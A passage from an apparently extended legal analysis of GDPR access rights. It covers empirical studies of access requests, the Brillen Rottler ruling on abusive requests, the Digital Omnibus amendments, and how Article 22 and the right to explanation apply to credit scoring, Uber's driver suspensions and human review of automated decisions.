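Ausloos and Dewitte tested the right from the customer's side in *Shattering One-Way Mirrors* (2018), sending requests to around sixty online service providers in the first half of 2017. On the whole, the companies did not handle the requests adequately. Ausloos and Dewitte attribute this to a lack of awareness, organisation and motivation, and to big differences in how companies dealt with the same kind of request. They still defend the right because it helps keep companies in check even if few people use it. They ran the test under the 1995 directive, so it cannot show whether the GDPR improved matters.

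For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. They did this in three rounds between 2015 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. Depending on the round, 19 to 26 percent of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply, and 15 to 53 percent fulfilled the request. The share that fulfilled it fell between the start of the GDPR and the last round. Between 7 and 13 percent of vendors made deceptive or misleading statements. The researchers blame the common practice of taking requests by email and processing them by hand.

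The supervisory authorities reached a more positive result in 2024, when 32 of them jointly examined the right of access and received answers from 1,185 controllers. According to the EDPB's report on the exercise, *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. Large organisations and those that received many requests did better, presumably because they have staff and routines for handling them. The problems included missing internal procedures, exceptions applied too broadly, and unnecessary hurdles such as excessive demands for identity documents.

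These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the authorities' evidence came from organisations describing their own practice, and a company with a sound written procedure can still send an incomplete reply. The sample also extended far beyond apps, to public bodies and established firms. Compliance may have improved since 2019, but no figure from the 2024 exercise measures how many people received everything they asked for.

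Careless companies can also send data to the wrong person. For *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019), Pavur sent access requests to 150 organisations in the name of Knerr, his fiancée, with her agreement. He used a few easily found details and an email address made up from her name. Of the 83 organisations known to hold data about her, 24 percent sent it without checking who was asking, and another 16 percent asked for identification that would have been easy to forge. A company that collects leaked passwords sent him some of hers. Another 39 percent of the 83 demanded strong proof of identity, which Pavur did not forge.

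In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Di Martino and colleagues used forged or publicly available details to request other people's data from 55 organisations, and 15 handed over personal data. Both experiments involved few victims, so their percentages are weak evidence about companies in general, and firms may have become more careful since. But the results show why a blanket ban on identity checks would be a mistake. For a company with customer accounts, the safest routine is to deliver the data inside the account. A credit agency could post the reply to an address it has already verified.

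### When a company may refuse: *Brillen Rottler*

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The usual example of an excessive request is a repeated one. In March 2026 the Court of Justice decided that even a first request can be excessive.

According to a case note on Mondaq, an Austrian resident identified as TC signed up in March 2023 for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician. Thirteen days later, TC requested access to the personal data it held. The optician refused, and TC demanded compensation. Brillen Rottler then asked a court in Arnsberg to rule that it owed nothing, arguing that TC was known for signing up to newsletters, sending access requests and claiming damages when something went wrong.

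In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) the Court set a two-part test for refusing a request as abusive. The company must show that the person did not make the request to learn how her data is used and check that the use is lawful. It must also show an "abusive intention", such as artificially creating the conditions for a payout. The company may use public information showing that the person has sent many requests to different firms and then claimed compensation. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, other relevant circumstances include whether she gave her data voluntarily, why she did so and how soon afterwards she asked for access. The Court set a high threshold, and wants companies to refuse requests on this ground only in exceptional cases.

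This is consistent with the dentist's case, where the patient also had a purpose other than data protection, but had really been treated and had not arranged the dispute. If Marta asks for her file because she plans to sue the mail-order shop over the €60 bill, the agency must answer. A short interval between sign-up and request does not prove abuse either, since someone may sign up for a newsletter, receive strange advertising within days and want to know why.

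The second half of the judgment favours people who ask in good faith. The Court of Justice confirmed that a company can owe damages even if all it did wrong was answer an access request badly, which some courts had doubted. The harm may be losing control over one's data or not knowing whether a company has used them. The person must prove that she actually suffered this harm, and she gets nothing if her own conduct was its "determining cause". Someone who hands over data only to set up a claim would therefore get no damages, even if the company was wrong to refuse the request.

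Answering a suspicious request takes staff time, but refusing it without good evidence breaches the GDPR and may lead to a claim for compensation. The law firm E+H, in *Access, Abuse, Damages*, also reads the judgment as allowing refusal of a first request only in exceptional circumstances. For a small shop, sending the newsletter subscriber his name and email address will usually be cheaper than collecting proof of his motives.

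### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission had proposed its own rule on abusive requests four months before this judgment, in the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. The Council was due to settle its position in June 2026, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a page by a Czech industry association, reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The Council of the EU's draft mandate from that month sets out the compromise then under discussion.

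| Article | In force now | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(5): refusing access | The company must show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | Adds abuse of the right for purposes other than data protection, and lowers the standard of proof for "excessive" | Adds requests made with an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate |
| 13: privacy notices | No notice needed where the person already has the information | Also exempts simple relationships with little data, if the person can be assumed to know who the controller is and what it wants the data for | Keeps the exemption but limits it further, and excludes employers and public bodies |
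| 22: automated decisions | A right not to be subject to them, with exceptions | Turns the right into a list of conditions under which they are allowed, and reads "necessary" for a contract more loosely | Keeps the right, but also the looser reading of "necessary" |

The member states reached agreement on 21 October. Their mandate makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that the Council's announcement does not specify how much easier. The June wording indicates the Council's thinking but is not its final text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the data protection part of the agreement matches a compromise that became known in early October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany's objections mostly concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact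 assessment.

Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, a GDPR-OMNIBUS website that scores members by how their amendments would affect privacy. The heads of government had called for a deal on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026, but on Parliament's timetable this one will miss that deadline.

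#### Refusing access requests

The Commission would let a company refuse if someone abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". On a narrow reading, the person must still do something abusive, such as the Commission's examples of provoking a refusal in order to claim damages or offering to withdraw the request in return for money. The wording could also mean that having another purpose is itself the abuse, in which case the dentist in *FT v DW* could have refused the patient's request.

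The Commission also wants to make abuse easier to prove. It argues that a company can judge from its own records whether a request has any basis but can hardly know what the person intends, so the company should have to prove abuse only to a reasonable level. According to an analysis on Mondaq, companies have traditionally found the existing standard very hard to meet, but the practical effect of the new one is speculative because a company would still need to point to an abuse. The Commission also counts "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive, which could include a request for everything from someone who doesn't know what the company holds.

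The Council's June draft is closer to *Brillen Rottler*. It requires the company to demonstrate abusive intention, drops the general reduction in the burden of proof and makes clear that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. But it adds an example of abuse, where someone uses the right with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure. A judge could limit this to people who try to delay or disrupt a trial, but an employer would probably argue that it also covers a dismissed worker who is looking for evidence.

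#### Notices and automated decisions

The exemption from Article 13 is meant for businesses such as a craftsman who writes down a client's address, and for sports clubs that manage their membership. Their clients and members already know who has their details and why. The exemption saves these organisations some paperwork, but people could still send them an access request. Marta's operator could not use the exemption because it handles data on a large scale and passes applications to a credit agency.

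The change to Article 22 matters more to her. A company may make an automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract. At present, if an employee could make the decision equally well, that counts against necessity. Under both the Commission's text and the June draft, it no longer would. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the Commission's redesign of the article. The June draft keeps the right in its old form but also keeps the looser test of necessity, so companies would gain much of what the Commission had offered them.

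#### Other amendments to the GDPR

Some of the remaining changes affect access indirectly. The Council did not change the definition of personal data, but Cornelißen describes a new rule that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. A data broker that receives coded records could then tell Marta that it holds no personal data about her. If the broker passes the records to someone who can decode them, the GDPR applies again.

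Companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The mandate also states that developers may rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data without consent when building and running AI systems. They would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, who could object.

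### The argument over cost and evidence

Companies complain about the work that access requests can involve. A customer can write a request in a minute, and the company may then have to search years of emails and black out other people's names. Companies also object to tactical requests, which some people make to put pressure on a company, for example in negotiations over severance pay, in the hope that it will settle to avoid the trouble. *Brillen Rottler* involved a pattern of this kind, in which the alleged goal was compensation.

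Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, would go further than the Commission. Its *Drucksache 34/26 (Beschluss)* (2026) suggests allowing one free access request every two years and considering whether to exclude data that the person supplied herself. A limit based on time would be easy to apply, and companies would not have to ask about motives. But a person who asked her bank for her file and was refused a loan three months later would have to pay to see the file again. Excluding the data she supplied would also prevent her from noticing that someone had entered them incorrectly.

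*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This estimate gives no separate figure for access requests, and the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. Industry groups argue in similarly general terms. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, for example, complains about overlapping and contradictory digital rules. There is no good public figure for how many access requests are tactical or what they cost.

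Critics reply that the law already deals with the worst cases. Since March 2026 a company can refuse a serial claimant's request if it can prove that the person is one. The studies of real requests also suggest that companies often fail to answer. A lower threshold for refusal would give reluctant companies another reason to refuse, and the person would have to file a complaint to find out whether that reason was valid.

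The most detailed objection to the proposal concerns employees. In a 2026 study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how four workplace cases that had ended in regulatory action or a successful claim would have gone under the proposed amendments. Turki describes the results for drivers on the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola.

Six Uber drivers requested their data and information on how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. An Amsterdam appeal court largely sided with drivers of both platforms in 2023. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that under the amended Article 12(5), a platform could reply that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute, not protecting their data. The drivers might then have to word their requests more precisely, challenge the refusal or pay for legal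 help to see records the platform already had. Turki reports Ponce Del Castillo's warning that employees whose employer has monitored them illegally may lack the evidence to prove it.

In another case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Under the new test of necessity, Uber could argue that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts, even if a human could have made the decision. This would strengthen its position but not guarantee a win. The court found that Uber had failed to show meaningful human involvement in the decisions about three of the four drivers, and the amendment keeps the right in Article 22(3) to have a person review the decision.

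The study is a thought experiment that applies the Commission's proposal to cases that workers or regulators had won, so it can identify rights that could be lost but not estimate how often this would happen. The six drivers would probably still get their data on the narrow reading of the proposal, but might not on the broad one. The narrow reading favors them because they had worked for Uber and had not invented a dispute to extract a payment. Parliament and the Council could remove most of the doubt by writing into Article 12(5) that collecting evidence for a legal claim is not, by itself, an abuse.

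## Which decisions count as automated: credit scores and drivers' accounts

Marta and the Uber drivers can ask for their data even if an employee made the decision against them. The right to learn the logic involved is narrower, because it is certain to apply only when the decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that someone else made the decision, as the German credit agency SCHUFA did, or that one of their employees made it, as Uber did. Both arguments mostly failed, but the outcomes depended on the facts, and a company with better procedures could still succeed.

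### The test and its exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, divides the definition of such a decision into three conditions, all of which must be met:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
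- The decision must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
- It must have a legal effect, such as ending a contract, or affect the person to a similar degree. Recital 71 gives the examples of an automatic refusal of online credit and online recruiting without human involvement.

Marta's refusal probably meets all three, since she lost the contract through a decision made by software alone. If the operator had used her profile only to choose which advertisement she saw, the effect would generally have been too small.

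A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, for example to detect fraud or tax evasion, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Digital Omnibus would loosen the contract condition. Sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, are subject to stricter limits, and under Recital 71 such decisions should not concern children.

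The safeguards in Article 22(3), including the right to have a human look at the case, apply when a company relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions. The Court of Justice requires national laws that authorise such decisions to provide the same safeguards. These laws must also oblige companies to use appropriate statistical methods, correct errors and prevent discrimination.

A decision therefore falls outside Article 22 if an employee really weighs the case before the company decides. Having an employee review the decision after the person complains is only one of the safeguards. If Marta phones the operator and a clerk reconsiders her application, the original refusal was still an automated decision, and she can still ask for the logic behind it.

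### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. The words "shall have the right" support the second reading, as does the article's position directly after the general right to object in Article 21. But Marta could hardly have used such a right, because she would have had to know about the software and object to it while the page was loading.

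The exceptions support reading the rule as a ban. If companies could automate decisions until somebody objected, they would have little need for explicit consent. Recital 71 also says that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed situations, which implies that they are not allowed in others.

*SCHUFA* settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, points out that individuals do not have to invoke it. A company must therefore know which exception it relies on before it switches the system on, and an authority can act against the company even if nobody has objected. Many people would never object. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a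 right to human intervention.

### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a German woman, OQ, a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by placing each one in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she considered wrong.

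SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions about contracts. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

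In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The Court applied three conditions. First, the word "decision" covers many kinds of acts that affect people, so it can include calculating a score. Second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Third, the score significantly affected OQ, even though the lender turned her down, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

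The Court was worried that companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. If OQ asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her, it would reply that it had not decided anything. The bank could not explain the score because it had received little more than the number. If a bank employee had signed the refusal, the bank could also say that its own decision was not automated. Each company might be right about its own part, and neither would owe OQ an explanation.

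This argument from the law's purpose is stronger than the argument from its wording. In ordinary language, a statement that someone has an 80 percent chance of repaying a loan is not a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) also finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do.

The legal status of a credit score depends on how much the recipient relies on it. The same score could be an automated decision when a bank nearly always follows it, but not when a landlord treats it as one of several considerations. A credit agency therefore has to know how its customers use its scores before it can tell which rules apply to its work.

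The judgment did not ban credit scoring. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to examine whether the score had been decisive in OQ's case, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA provided the required safeguards. An agency like SCHUFA usually has no contract with the people it scores, and many of them have not given it explicit consent, so it may need a national law that authorises its scoring.

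Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act covered scoring. It required a scientifically recognised method and prohibited scores based only on addresses. It also limited which unpaid debts could count, for instance to those the debtor had not disputed after at least two written reminders. But the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, because the section regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

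Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land lists a September 2025 decision in which the Austrian authority found certain automated credit scoring indicators unlawful. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an authority's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting the site.

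In Marta's case, the agency's score and the operator's refusal could both be automated decisions. She can therefore ask the agency how it calculated the score and the operator how it used the score.

### Uber and Ola before the Amsterdam courts

Uber said that its own employees, not another company, had made the decision. Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola, nearly all of them from the UK, took the companies to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported them.

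In two of the three cases, the drivers wanted evidence that they were employees, arguing in part that software controlled them. They asked for their data and for information about the software, including how Ola calculated fraud scores. In the third case, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud challenged the closures and asked for the logic behind them.

#### The first judgments

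The Amsterdam District Court rejected most of the claims about automated decisions in March 2021. It found that the drivers had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers significantly affected them. It came to the same conclusion about Ola's earnings profiles, its detection of irregularities and its assignment of trips.

The drivers won on one point. Ola's system automatically imposed a financial penalty on a driver when it classified a ride as invalid. The court held that the penalty significantly affected the driver's contractual rights, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, knew of no earlier case in which a court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation.

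The drivers whose accounts Uber had closed lost their case. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq, Uber argued that its software only signalled possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The drivers did not contest this. Under Dutch civil procedure, as Gellert and colleagues explain, courts treat uncontested statements as proven, so the Amsterdam court never examined how thorough the reviews were.

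A month later, in a default judgment, the same court seemed to take the opposite view. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the order of 14 April, in which the court treated dismissals of UK drivers as automated decisions and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. Uber had not defended the case, so the judgment is weak evidence of what a court would decide after hearing both sides.

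#### The appeal

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the three March 2021 cases and largely sided with the drivers. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the case about closed accounts involved four drivers, the case about access to Uber's data involved six, and the case against Ola involved three. The court found that several of the companies' processes met the Article 22 test, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring the probability of fraud. Uber and Ola had to explain which factors they had considered and roughly how much each counted.

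The court limited this right to fully automated decisions, a limit Metikoš (2023) criticises in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The Dutch text of Article 15(1)(h) can also cover partly automated decisions, but the court preferred a narrower reading based on the English and French texts. Metikoš argues that those texts also allow the broader reading, because they require information about the logic "at least" in Article 22 cases. The Austrian authority had already granted a request for this information in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated.

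On the Dutch reading, a driver has no right to an explanation under this provision if an employee really made the decision, even if software did most of the preparation. The drivers' claims in the case about closed accounts therefore depended on what Uber's employees had done.

#### Why the review failed for three drivers

Under Uber's formal procedure, software searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the risk team made the final decision. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the appeal, internal protocols also required them to look at facts besides the software's signal.

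Three of the four drivers had received messages accusing them of fraud without saying what they had done. Uber could not explain to the court how its employees had influenced these decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not show that the work of its risk team in Krakow was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and then decided their cases based on a conversation.

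The fourth driver had received details of the alleged conduct, and Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court found that it made real human involvement plausible enough, so this driver lost.

An interview is an imperfect test of whether a review was real. An employee could check trip records and clear half of the accused drivers without speaking to any of them, or interview every driver and still follow the software each time. The interview mattered here because Uber had so little other evidence. The court wanted to know what employees had done in these cases, so the practical lesson for companies is to keep proof of that as well as a protocol describing what employees should do. A note listing the records an employee had checked, and why they supported the accusation, would probably have helped Uber more than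 the protocol did.

The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning the appeal. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still had not complied in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, complains in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

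### The fine of August 2026

The largest penalty for automated decisions about drivers came from a complaint to a supervisory authority. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's main establishment in the EU is in the Netherlands.

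The same complaint had already led to two Dutch fines against Uber, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. Uber is contesting both. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a further fine of €824,990,000.

The case concerns events from 2018 to 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority considered all of these decisions automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

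The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority based the fine on the notice duty in Article 13 as well as on Article 22. Uber has since stopped the violations.

The appeal court had found that the employees' review of decisions was too weak. Here the authority found no review at all, so its decision gives little guidance on how much review is enough. But it extends the enforcement of Article 22 to temporary suspensions, which may be much more common than permanent ones.

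Uber disputes the facts and calls the fine "disproportionate", according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company points to its human reviews and drivers' options for disputing a suspension. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

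The figure of 126 covers just one of the years in question and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it isn't the total number of drivers affected. The authority has not published a total.

The authority set the fine at roughly 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover, which was about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4 percent. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had made a final decision. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

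The length of the suspensions could matter on appeal. A driver whom Uber blocks for an hour may lose one or two fares, but a two-week block may leave a driver unable to pay the rent. Article 22 does not set a minimum duration, so a court could treat short and long suspensions differently.

In a newer Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaks the ban whenever its system sets a driver's pay or allocates a trip without human involvement. The appeal court had already accepted in 2023 that prices and ride assignments can be automated decisions, but the drivers in that case asked only for information about them. If the foundation wins, Uber may have to change how it runs its ordinary business, since it could hardly have an employee review every trip before offering it to a driver.

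### How much human involvement is enough?

Some laws avoid this question by dropping the word "solely". Under the GDPR, the answer still matters and depends on what the human does.

#### An employee who approves everything

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when an employee merely signs off on what the software proposes. The European authorities' guidelines treat such rubber-stamping as a fully automated decision. For human involvement to count, they require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch authority added that reviewers must actually use that power when a case calls for it.

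It is harder to tell from the outside whether they do. Suppose software accuses 1,000 drivers of fraud and an employee clears five of them. If only those five were innocent, the employee made no mistakes. If 200 were innocent, the employee missed 195. Because a careful reviewer and a careless one can overrule the software equally often, a regulator also needs to know how often the software is wrong. One way to test the employee would be to add some files with known errors to their normal work and count how many they catch.

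Companies rarely publish how often their employees overrule an automated system. Uber's lack of such figures counted against it in Amsterdam. The announcements of the 2026 fine contain no figures either, because the authority found that nobody had reviewed the decisions. The closest thing to a published rate is the finding in *SCHUFA* that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", but this is a court's description of banking practice, not a measured rate. It also does not show how often banks reject people with good scores.

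*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), describes several reasons to expect that employees overrule software too rarely. A computer's recommendation can seem rational or even infallible. Employees may lack the time, background knowledge or skills to judge the individual case. They may also follow the recommendation because it reduces their own responsibility if something goes wrong. Researchers call this tendency to trust computers "automation bias". These explanations are plausible, but a court could not derive a numerical threshold from them.

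#### A score that ranks files

A recruiter who has software rank 500 applications and reads only the top 30 makes a human decision about those 30 applicants. Nobody has read the other 470 applications, so the ranking has in effect rejected those applicants automatically, even though a human chose among the finalists. If the recruiter reads all 500 and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first, the case for applying Article 22 is much weaker.

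Loan decisions are a less clear case when a bank employee sees a score next to each application. In 2021, Gellert and colleagues wrote that Article 22 arguably did not apply when an employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. *SCHUFA* has since weakened that view for cases where banks nearly always follow an outside agency's score.

It is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies if the bank calculates the score itself. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another uses it, and that gap does not exist when one bank does both. But if the bank's employee follows the score almost every time, a court could still find the employee's review symbolic, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber's risk team.

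#### A language model that drafts the decision

An insurance employee might give a claim file to a language model, which proposes a refusal and writes a letter giving the reasons. The employee then reads and signs the letter. Whether Article 22 applies again depends on how much the employee contributes to the decision, not on whether the company calls its software artificial intelligence.

If the employee studies the claim and decides to refuse it before asking the model to write the letter, a human has made the decision. If the refusal comes from the model and the employee checks only that the letter is polite and well written, nobody has reviewed the claim. Most real cases probably fall between these two, for example when the employee compares two or three facts in the letter with the file.

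A finished letter may be harder to review than a bare score. An employee who sees a score of 38 has to look elsewhere for the reasons, but a letter includes reasons that can sound convincing even if the model has overlooked a document. To show that its employees make the decisions themselves, the insurer could have them record their own view of the claim before they see the model's proposal. It could then track how often the two differ and which one it follows when they do.

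## The right to an explanation after a decision

The decision to refuse Marta a phone contract was fully automated, so she can ask the operator and the credit agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase covers the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the software, until the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that it covers both. Courts in Austria and Germany have since ordered credit agencies to explain their scores, but Austria's highest administrative court has made it harder to qualify for an explanation.

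### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

An explanation of a system describes how the software treats everyone. The agency could tell people that it scores them from 0 to 100, that unpaid bills count more than changes of address, and that operators usually refuse applicants who score below 40. It could publish all this before Marta applies.

An explanation of a decision describes what happened to one person. Marta might learn that she scored 38 and would have scored 52 without the unpaid €60 bill. The agency can write this only after it has scored her.

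Marta could use the general description to object to the method, for example because it uses addresses at all, but not to find out why she lost the contract.

For simple software, the two explanations are nearly the same. If the agency published a complete table of points, Marta could add up her own score. But when software combines hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on each other, no general description short enough to read would let her work out her score.

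### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Goodman and Flaxman started the argument two years before the GDPR applied with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). They wrote that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They based this on the duty to provide information about the logic involved and on the safeguards for automated decisions, but said little about the legal details.

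They were more interested in whether machine learning could meet such a demand. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could tell which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. A company could meet this minimum by describing its system, so even the paper that made the right famous did not clearly require reasons for a single decision.

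Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They looked for a binding right to such reasons in each GDPR provision that might contain one, and found none:

- Article 22(3) does not list an explanation among its safeguards, and the mention in Recital 71 is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation into the article itself, so its absence from the final text looked deliberate.
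- Articles 13 and 14 require a notice before any decision exists, when the company can describe only its system.
- Article 15 lets people ask afterwards, but it repeats the wording of the notice articles and refers to "envisaged consequences", which points to the future. The same words should therefore require the same general description.

Wachter and colleagues did not oppose a right to an explanation. They recommended adding one to Article 22(3).

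The drafting history was their best evidence, but lawmakers can also drop a phrase because they think another provision already covers it. Their argument from identical wording is weaker since *RW v Österreichische Post*, the 2023 case about recipients, in which the Court of Justice gave the same words a stronger meaning in access requests than in notices. Reading "the logic involved" this way also makes practical sense, because a company that answers a request after a decision knows things it could not have known when it wrote the notice.

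*Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) argued that the GDPR's articles were enough to establish a right to an explanation without the recital. In their view, information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for instance to contest a refusal. They also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision. Scoring software normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who really understands it and knows her own data can work out why it refused her. This is convincing for a table of points, but with a complicated model the applicant could not work out the reason herself, and the company would have to do it for her.

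In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé argued that the GDPR gives people a right to understand both the data and how an algorithm uses them, including what the algorithm does in practice. They called this "legibility". They read Article 15 together with Article 22, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

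In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale also doubted the legal basis, but their main objection was that an explanation was probably the wrong remedy. Someone refused a loan usually wants the loan, or at least a fair assessment. Many people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, a problem Edwards and Veale called the "transparency fallacy". One person's explanation also reveals little about discrimination, which often becomes visible only when someone compares groups. They put more hope in duties that apply before anybody complains, such as impact assessments and certification, and in rights such as erasure.

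Wachter and colleagues disagreed with their critics about what the GDPR requires. A court could settle that question, but not whether explanations do people much good.

### What the expert wanted CK to receive

An operator refused CK, an Austrian woman, a €10 contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her unable to pay. The agency argued that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. In 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour, holding that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, or had at least failed to justify withholding the information. After the ruling, CK still did not know why she had received that rating.

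The court's decision ordering "meaningful information" was final, but no one could enforce it until someone determined what that phrase meant. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who drew up a list. The last column of the table shows the outcome for each item under the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

| What the expert wanted | What CK could do with it | After the judgment |
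|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | See what went into the score and spot mistakes | The agency must make clear which of her data it used |
| The mathematical formula | Recalculate the score | Not enough by itself, and the agency does not necessarily owe the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor | See what counted against her | The Court did not rule on this item separately |
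| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | See whether a change in her data would have mattered | Close to the Court's own suggestion about different data |
| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule | Test whether the agency really used that rule | If it contains other people's data, an authority or court decides how much she may see |

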